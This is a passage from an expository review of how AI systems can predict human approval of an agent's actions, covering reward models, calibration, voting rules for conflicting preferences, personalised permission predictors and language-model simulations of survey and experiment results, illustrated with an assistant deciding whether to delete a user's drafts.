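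The best choice depends on the data and the size of the model. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* notes that a scoring model with enough examples from the task can be more accurate than a prompted model, and cheaper to run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scoring models do better than models that write their judgments at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but gain little from growing to 70 billion. Models that write their judgments improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. They also have an advantage when a judge has to follow an argument. On mathematical reasoning in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), they do better than most scoring models, which reach only about 70%.

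### What more preference data improves

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of much larger datasets in *WorldPM*. They turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into comparisons by assuming that people prefer the answer with more net votes. They then trained scoring models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs.

More data steadily improved the ability of models of every size to spot answers with planted errors and answers that were well written but irrelevant or incomplete. But on tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, the smallest model did not improve at all, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on harder ones, and the largest improved on all of them.

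The third group of tests recorded which answer people, or in one case GPT-4, liked better. On these tests, the loss soon stopped falling for models of every size, and sometimes rose. Length appears to be part of the reason. Early in training, the model correctly predicted 82% of pairs in which voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. It gradually improved on the second kind and relied less on length, which made it worse at predicting raters who do like long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more data still did not help, and the researchers do not settle why.

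Training on the votes first made later training on a small set of careful judgments more effective. When the largest model was then trained on about 7,000 expert comparisons, the earlier training raised its accuracy on a set of programming pairs from 60.8% to 69.3%, but raised its agreement with the choices of ordinary chatbot users only from 64.8% to 66.7%. If approval of agents' actions follows the same pattern, more data should help a predictor detect that a script does something its description omits, but should help less in predicting whether a given user minds having her drafts archived.

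### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare reward models on a fixed set of questions with known good and bad answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. On most of them, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The best model tested, an 8-billion-parameter scoring model from Skywork, reached 84.1%, and the best prompted general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79.5%. Both did worst at checking whether answers followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", on which the Skywork model scored 66.3%.

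One part of the benchmark tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers when the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, and a good reward model should score both above any wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the right ones. Otherwise, a system trained on those scores gains more from switching between correct answers than from correcting a wrong one.

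Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to various test questions, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark scores. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good systems, and some of the highest-scoring models produced poor ones because they came from a different base model than the system being trained.

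Scores have since risen a little. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) lists 86.5% for another version of the Skywork model and 87.5% for a version of Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. The gains in 2026 are more specialised. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) presents a judge, built on a model with only 4 billion parameters, that derives a checklist from the task and uses tools to verify each item. It scores 55.0% on the benchmark's instruction-following questions, compared with 41.9% for the next best model in the paper's comparison. The Skywork model scores 66.3% on the same questions, though, and larger reasoning models come first on three other benchmarks.

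These figures are weak evidence of how well a model would predict a user's approval. *UXBench Pro* (2026) points out that such benchmarks mainly measure correctness, not what different users prefer. Two users can reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should archive old drafts, but not about whether a colour is in the rainbow.

### Calibration and rare refusals

A permission classifier that compares a probability with a fixed limit needs good *calibration*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, users should approve about 90% of the actions to which it gives a 90% probability of approval. To measure calibration, a developer groups predictions by probability, such as those between 80% and 90%, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of actions that users approved. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap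 between the two, weighted by group size.

Accuracy alone is misleading when refusals are rare. If users approve 97% of actions, a model that always predicts approval is 97% accurate but never stops an action. Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either, because a model that assigns every action a 97% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose users refuse 30 of 1,000 actions. A model that always predicts approval makes 30 mistakes. A more useful model gives 50 suspicious actions a 50% chance of approval, and users refuse 25 of them. It gives the other 950 a 99.5% chance, and users refuse 5 of those. Using this model to block the 50 suspicious actions also results in 30 mistakes, because 25 acceptable actions are blocked and 5 bad ones are let through.

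| | 97% for every action | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Refused actions stopped | 0 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The *Brier score* does distinguish the two models. It is the average squared difference between prediction and answer:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model can lower its score only by matching frequencies more closely or by separating likely approvals from likely refusals. Because 97% of actions are approved, even a useless model that always predicts the average approval rate scores close to zero, so developers should compare any other model's score with that baseline.

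Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with the classes reversed in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. They studied about 66,000 suggestions a coding assistant made to 113 developers at a large technology company. Their error rates imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would be about 90% accurate. They prompted a language model with only numerical facts about each case, such as how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. It was 86.4% accurate but identified just 3.8% of the accepted suggestions. A small neural network trained on the same facts was 97.3% accurate and identified 86.4% of them.

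None of the network's twelve features describes the suggested code. The two most important were the version of the programming software and the developer's past acceptance rate. These features may be good enough for hiding unwanted suggestions, but a permission classifier built this way would let a destructive command through for any user who usually approves commands.

The researchers gave the rare acceptances more weight in the loss to keep the network from ignoring them. If 10% of suggestions are accepted, weights of 0.9 for acceptances and 0.1 for rejections make both classes count equally. But these weights also turn a true 10% chance of acceptance into a prediction of 50%, which the developer has to reverse with the same kind of odds correction that invented training cases require. Jiang and colleagues write that the weighting improves calibration. Their results can't confirm this,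 because the cross-entropy they report for every method is about 13.8 times its error rate. That ratio results from rounding each prediction to an almost certain yes or no, which discards the probabilities.

### Estimating uncertainty

A developer can train an *ensemble*, a set of predictors that differ slightly, to help tell whether a predicted approval of 80% reflects disagreement among users or the model's own uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained predictors on different samples of answers and averaged their results. If five predictors all rate an action between 78% and 82%, their training data probably included plenty of similar cases. If their ratings range from 45% to 98%, the result depends on which few examples each one was trained on, and the developer should collect more. But agreement is weak evidence of safety, because predictors with the same gaps in their data can all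 make the same mistake.

A language model that gives verdicts can answer the same question several times. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the agreement among five quick answers to decide whether a case needs longer reasoning. Measuring agreement takes little compute, but it shows only how consistent the model is with itself.

A model can also predict a range of scores directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible score for an answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a spread of scores. When the researchers set aside the 30% of comparisons about which the model was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. An assistant could similarly benefit from asking its user about the cases where the model is uncertain.

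The spread was less useful when the model had to choose every time. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's average score, to penalise uncertainty, improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. The spread was also only a rough guide to human disagreement. The predicted helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that people had rated both low and high, but also for 38% of those on which people roughly agreed.

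### Predicting which code programmers accept

Mozannar and colleagues built an approval predictor from the everyday work of 535 Microsoft programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The programmers could accept a suggestion with a keystroke or reject it by continuing to type. Over two weeks, they saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523, or about 20%.

The aim was to hide suggestions that would waste the programmer's time. Showing one costs the time to wait for it and check it, and an accepted suggestion saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. Showing it is worthwhile only if

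P(accept) > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, waiting takes 1 second and an accepted suggestion saves 20 seconds, the programmer benefits only when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. The researchers could not predict checking times well, so they estimated the probability of acceptance and used fixed limits.

The features included the length of the suggestion, Copilot's confidence in it, numerical representations of the code, and the programmer's last five actions. The best model used gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The model adds up the trees' outputs to get the score.

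The model was 81.1% accurate on programmers who were not in its training data. Always predicting rejection would have been 77.5% accurate, because programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. The model's ranking of suggestions is therefore a better indication of what it learned. It scored a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure fell to 63% without any information about the suggestion, so the suggested code mattered here. It rose slightly, from 78% to 79.5%, in a version that could learn from each programmer's other sessions.

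The expected calibration error was 0.10, which the researchers consider good. That may be good enough for hiding suggestions, where a mistake wastes a few seconds. But for a permission classifier whose users approve 97% of actions, an average error of 10 percentage points would be larger than most of the differences the classifier has to detect.

The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the model had hidden suggestions during those two weeks. It could have hidden 52.9% of them, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Out of 1,000 suggestions, it would have hidden 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted. Of the remaining 471, they had accepted 179, or 38%. The researchers give 45.6%, but their formula subtracts too few of the hidden acceptances. The filter would have raised the acceptance rate considerably, but it would also have hidden a fifth of the suggestions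 that programmers accepted.

The programmer's activity at the time may matter as much as the code. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. The programmers could have known which suggestions they had accepted when they chose the labels, so the true benefit may be smaller. Copilot's logs do not record what the programmer was doing.

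Finally, the researchers tested whether a similar model could choose what to suggest. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had the model rate how likely each fragment was to be accepted. When the programmer had already written a line or more, the top-rated fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, a word or symbol such as "return". Programmers are more likely to accept a short fragment because it contains less that could be wrong, so an assistant that chose suggestions by predicted acceptance would offer them very little code.

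## Whose approval is predicted when people disagree

A predictor trained on many people's answers gives each action a single score, even if those people disagree. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users would mildly like it to delete their old drafts, and 40% would strongly object. On a scale where leaving the drafts alone is worth 0 to everyone, deletion is worth +1 to each user in the majority and −10 to each in the minority. Its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so deleting everyone's drafts would do more harm than good.

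If the developer asks users to choose between the two options, and everyone picks the one they prefer, deletion wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores deletion 0.41 higher than leaving the drafts alone, because σ(0.41) = 0.60. The scores would be the same if the minority objected only slightly, or if every user was nearly indifferent and chose deletion 60% of the time. Yes-or-no answers don't distinguish these three populations either, because a predicted approval of 0.6 fits all of them.

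Inconsistent answers contain some information about how strongly people feel. If each user chooses with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry formula gives for these values, someone in the majority picks deletion 73% of the time, and someone in the minority almost never does. Deletion then wins 44% of the comparisons and gets the lower score. But users who valued deletion at −5 would also almost never pick it, so the answers hardly distinguish their objection from one twice as strong.

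### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the predictor's input. It may be who is answering, what day it is, or which instructions the person received. They proved that a predictor fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks options by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory:

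B(a) = the average, over all other options b, of P(people choose a over b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options.

Suppose the assistant can also archive the drafts. The majority prefers deletion to archiving and archiving to leaving the drafts alone. The minority likes archiving best and deletion least. If everyone answers consistently, the comparisons come out as follows, with the fitted scores measured from deletion:

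| | Against deletion | Against archiving | Against leaving alone | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Archive | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Leave alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Archiving gets the highest score, although most users prefer deletion to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The scores also imply that 58% of users prefer archiving to deletion, when only 40% do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models can fit every individual but not the population's combined choices.

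In this case the Borda count picks a good compromise, archiving, because the comparisons include leaving the drafts alone, which is nobody's first choice. Without that option, deletion would beat archiving by 60% to 40%. A developer can therefore change which action the predictor favours by changing the options that people compare. The Borda count doesn't measure how much the minority would suffer, so archiving would win by the same margin if the minority disliked deletion only slightly.

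Users who understand this can also exploit it. If slightly more than a third of the majority falsely claim they would rather have the drafts left alone than archived, archiving's Borda count falls below 60% and deletion wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

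The predictor ranks options by their average value if hidden context affects every option's value like the same kind of random noise. In general, no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, however many people answer, because two populations can value the options differently on average and still produce identical comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be. They describe a single reward model as fitted to a "mythical user", and measure *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what the method selects. They assume that users value each option between 0 and 1 and choose at random according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant β for how decisively they choose. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

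(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for some population. When β is 5, users almost always choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0, but the method may still achieve only about 40% of the best possible average.

For large β, the Borda count's guarantee is at best about half as good as this limit allows. It is much worse when the developer also requires the trained system to stay close to the original model, as developers usually do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit in both settings. It is designed to find a mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average. But these are worst-case guarantees, and in the table above this method would always select deletion, because deletion wins both of its comparisons.

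### The groups whose opinions reward models match

Developers usually combine answers without recording who gave them, so researchers have tried to work out afterwards whose opinions a reward model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models with American opinion surveys covering 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle converted the scores into percentages with a Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options, then measured how closely these percentages matched each group's answers. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. When the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Describing a group in the prompt did little to move a model towards that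 group's opinions, and most models matched better without the description.

These results mostly date from 2024 and involve older models. The method also treats indifference as divided opinion, so a model that scores every answer equally will appear to match any evenly split group. Some of the similarity between the rankings may therefore reflect which groups are most divided.

Newer reward models have biases that an average can hide. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates 27 reward models and examines five closely. The leading models prefer text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but they prefer text that follows stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies cancel out, so the average bias is close to zero.

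*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests whether reward models score the same response differently depending on the person described in the prompt. A recent Skywork reward model systematically gave higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some such biases to the language models that developers build reward models from, so the raters may not be the only source.

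### Predicting a range of reactions

A developer who doesn't know what the hidden context is can still estimate how much it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of scores for each option. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people choose a over b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same shape as the logistic curve. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two groups with opposing views.

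The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful one. The models were not told which instructions applied to each comparison. The researchers then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the first version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined, which showed that the model had detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions.

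The researchers then looked at prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher than a safe one 25.1% of the time. With the version that used evenly spaced scores, the harmful response ranked higher 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but only 13.4% when they compared the scores at the lowest 1% of each distribution. This version's accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

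A similarly cautious assistant might leave the drafts alone if the predictor showed that some users would hate to lose them. However, a 60–40 split could come from a small difference in means with a narrow spread or a large difference with a wide spread, so the model has to infer the spread from comparisons with other options. The version with a mean and standard deviation also assumes a symmetrical distribution, so if 60% of users choose deletion over leaving the drafts alone, it must give deletion the higher mean, even though deletion's true average is −3.4.

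### Groups and juries

A distribution shows how many people would object, but not who they are. Predicting the answers of named groups is one way to find out. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tests how well two language models, Claude and Llama, predict American voters' choices from their characteristics. Claude's estimates were off by at most 3.1 percentage points for the whole electorate, but by up to 10.8 points for some large groups. Both models underestimated the Democratic vote among men and among people with no more than a high-school education. The models exaggerated real differences between groups, which is a serious fault in a predictor meant to represent those groups.

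*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicts individual people's ratings and lets the developer choose whose ratings count. It uses online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model combines a language model's representation of the comment with what it has learned about each rater and the groups that rater belongs to. A developer might fill a jury's twelve seats with six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the results. It repeats this with other matching raters and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

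Across 24,545 ratings of new comments, a standard model that made one prediction per comment was wrong by 0.90 points on average. A model given only the raters' groups was wrong by 0.81, and one also given the raters' individual identities was wrong by 0.61. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The standard model also predicted Black raters' scores much less accurately than Asian raters' scores, with errors of 1.12 and 0.83. Modelling individuals reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that the study didn't test a model given the raters' identities but not their groups, so the group labels may add nothing once the model has each rater's identity.

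The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of their designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset would imply, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. A jury makes the choice of judges visible, but someone still has to choose them, and can pick only from the kinds of people who rated the original data.

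### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine predicts how each member of a group would react and then holds a simulated election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with British participants, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process has four steps:

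1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A *personalised reward model* reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.

Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

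To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and paid one member of each to act as mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the simulated election contributed more to endorsement than any other part of the system.

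The researchers also used numerical representations of the text to measure how much weight the minority's position had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 after the criticism. Participants' views also moved closer together, which did not happen in groups that only read one another's opinions.

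Predicting each person separately lets the developer choose how to combine the predictions. For example, the Schulze method would choose deletion in the table above, because deletion beats every other option head-to-head and the method always selects such an option. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes an earlier version of the system that could instead consider only the most dissatisfied participant. That rule would reject deletion, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences and rewards people who exaggerate. Any rule also favours the participants whom the model predicts best, perhaps those who write fluently in standard English.

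The experiment shows that such predictions are good enough to find statements that small groups like. An assistant faces a harder problem when people disagree about an action, such as deleting a shared folder, because it must either delete the folder or keep it, whereas a statement can satisfy everyone by describing their disagreement fairly.

### Predicting one user's permissions

An action that affects only one user doesn't require combining different people's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a particular person would let an assistant share a particular piece of data. They recruited 205 Americans and described situations such as booking a flight. For each piece of data, participants could share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

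A personal predictor can help more with some types of data than with others. Participants divided almost evenly over sharing account credentials, but nearly all gave the same answer about their music listening history. A single predictor for everyone would work well for music history but would be wrong about credentials for about half the users.

The researchers' predictor has two parts. One is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which takes as input a user's earlier decisions, age, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. The other uses *collaborative filtering*, the technique behind many film recommendations, to find people who made similar decisions and predict the user's choice in a new case from what those people chose. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions as extra examples.

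The combined system was 85.1% accurate on new requests. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so always predicting permission would have been 69.3% accurate. The language model alone reached 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, so combining them helped only slightly. The system would have shared data in 15% of the cases where users had refused, and withheld it in 15% of those where they had agreed. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%.

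Without the user's earlier decisions, the system was only 66.9% accurate, which is worse than always predicting permission, although it caught 69% of refusals. Adding the user's decisions from one to four earlier situations raised accuracy to 77.7%. A few of a person's choices were evidently more useful for prediction than their age, education and general attitudes.

Accuracy also varied widely between users, from 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the system predicted best to 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It was 49% for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Accuracy was also low for payment details, at 59.1%, mostly because the system withheld them from tasks for which users would have shared them.

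These figures cover only the answers "always" and "never", which made up about 45% of all answers. In the rest, participants had asked the assistant to check with them next time, so even a correct prediction would not have given them what they wanted.

### Arguments for and against personal predictors

The main argument for personal prediction is that it can give each user a different result. In the folder example, deleting everyone's drafts has an average value of −3.4 and deleting nobody's has a value of 0. A perfect personal predictor would delete only the majority's drafts, for an average value of +0.6.

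An imperfect predictor can easily lose this advantage. With error rates like those in the permission study, an assistant using it would delete the drafts of 85% of the majority and 15% of the minority, for an average value of 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.4 × 0.15 × 10 = −0.09. This is far better than treating everyone like the majority, but slightly worse than never deleting anything. With these values, an assistant should delete a user's drafts without asking only if the predicted chance of approval is above 10/11, or about 91%.

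Such confidence is hard to reach with only a few answers from each person. As *PerSPL* (2026) points out, a shared model can learn from everybody's answers, but a personal model has to learn about each user from that user's limited feedback. A simple compromise starts from the approval rate m in the whole population and treats it as if it were k answers from the user:

estimated approval = (k × m + number of approvals) / (k + number of answers)

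With m = 0.6 and k = 4, three refusals lower the estimate to 34% and ten lower it to 17%. If people hold firm, opposing views, k should be much smaller, because a single refusal then reveals which side the user is on. If the same person's answers vary a lot from day to day, k should be larger.

Much of the research on personal reward models gives little evidence of how they would work with ordinary users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a dataset with about 3,750 comparisons from each of 40 people, and cuts the training data to 50 to 150 comparisons per person to imitate realistic conditions. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its methods on constructed or simulated users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores below 76% accuracy in every subject area.

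Predicting what a particular person would approve of also requires records about that person. Wu and colleagues' system uses a list of what each user would and wouldn't share, and the list itself could reveal what the user wants to hide. Collaborative filtering needs such lists from many people. Users may later change their minds, but few systems in the research literature let them edit or revoke permissions they have already given, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems.

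Finally, the user may not be the only person affected. If the old drafts belong partly to a co-author, a perfect prediction of the user's approval doesn't show whether the co-author would object. In the permission study, participants refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time. A predictor trained on those answers predicts what the parents will allow, which may differ from what the children want. An assistant could predict the reactions of everyone affected, but it often has no record of their earlier choices and may be unable to identify them.

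## How accurately models predict human reactions

An assistant that has no record of a person's earlier choices must rely on general knowledge of how people react. Language models have learned a lot of this from text, and researchers have tested the models' predictions against the results of surveys, experiments and elections.

In the folder example, a developer might want any of four forecasts: what share of users would object if an AI deleted their old drafts, how much a warning would reduce that share, whether a particular user would object, and what she would do when she found the drafts gone. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

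### Average opinion

Models do best on questions that pollsters ask often. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) tested synthetic polls, in which a language model answers in place of survey participants. One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The researchers' company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a model may have been trained on many polls about Trump's approval and few or none about the newer questions. Published polls also don't cover most of the things an AI agent might do.

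In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Synthetic respondents also make some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. An assistant relying on such a forecast might conclude that almost nobody would mind a deletion that a sizeable minority would resent.

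The largest test on unfamiliar questions used *digital twins*, which are language models that receive a long record of one person's answers and reply as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Asking five to ten randomly chosen people would estimate the people's average about as accurately.

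### The effect of changing a situation

Experiments measure how much a change in a situation moves people's answers, for example by comparing the average answers of a group shown a message and a group shown nothing. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but still comparable to those of pooled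 expert forecasts.

The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Doubling every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged, so a correlation of 0.85 can't reveal this error. A developer could use such a model to choose the better of two warnings, but would overestimate how many objections the warning prevents.

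Models exaggerate effects by widely varying amounts, so halving their forecasts would not reliably correct them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for two-hour interviews, surveys and experiments. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each participant. Across five experiments, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when the model had only participants' demographics, and 4.9 times too large when it also had their interviews and survey answers. This is partly because the simulated people differ too little from one another, which makes any gap between two groups look large by comparison. In one experiment, the simulations based on demographics showed a significant effect, but the real participants did not.

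Asking a model for the size of an effect directly seems to work better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies whose results appeared only after the models' training data ended. One question concerned how much a change in a shop's pricing would alter the chance that a visitor bought something. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, the test covered 862 effects from 21 papers:

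| Forecast | Median error (standard deviations) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |

The line of best fit between GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, close to the 1 that perfect calibration would give. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except the oldest, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and the models were usually less accurate where they gave wider ranges. An assistant could use such a range to decide when its forecast of a reaction is too vague to act on.

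The studies that Vivalt could use may have been unusually easy to forecast. She extracted 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 had a result that matched closely enough and passed her other checks. Forecasts also tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions, while an assistant often has only a short instruction such as "tidy my project folder". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that models forecasting economic field experiments have had blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms, which can matter when people judge an AI's conduct.

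Training a model on human answers also improves its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies left out of the training data were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than before this training.

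### One person's answer

Park and colleagues also tested whether their simulations gave the same answers as the people they imitated. They used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and withheld from the model whichever answer it was predicting.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
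| Model with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect a model to reach 100%. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, which gives 92% for the model with interviews and surveys. Always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on this measure without any information about the person, so it is more informative to measure improvement over that baseline. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, while knowing someone's demographics closed almost none of it.

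Peng and colleagues' digital twins did much worse, although each was given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Their accuracy was equivalent to an average error of 1.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.52 for a model given only demographics, 1.60 for one given no information about the person, and 2.2 for random answers. The twins' answers correlated with people's at only 0.20, so they barely predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

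The two studies used different models, but their different questions probably account for much of the gap. The interviews by Park and colleagues stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, and the twins' records of personality tests and economic preferences were less relevant to them. This fits the permission study by Wu and colleagues, in which a few earlier decisions about sharing data were more useful than a user's age and general attitudes. To predict whether a user would mind losing her drafts, an assistant would probably learn more from two earlier decisions about her files than from a long personality test.

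Relevant information needn't take long to collect. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the model version without survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Developers should still check that a predictor uses the information it has about each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models can predict people's personality scores with a low average error by staying close to the population average.

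### Actual behaviour

The interviews did not help predict what people did with money. Park and colleagues' participants played five games in which they could keep, share or invest real sums. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with interviews and surveys was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every participant would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choice that earns the most.

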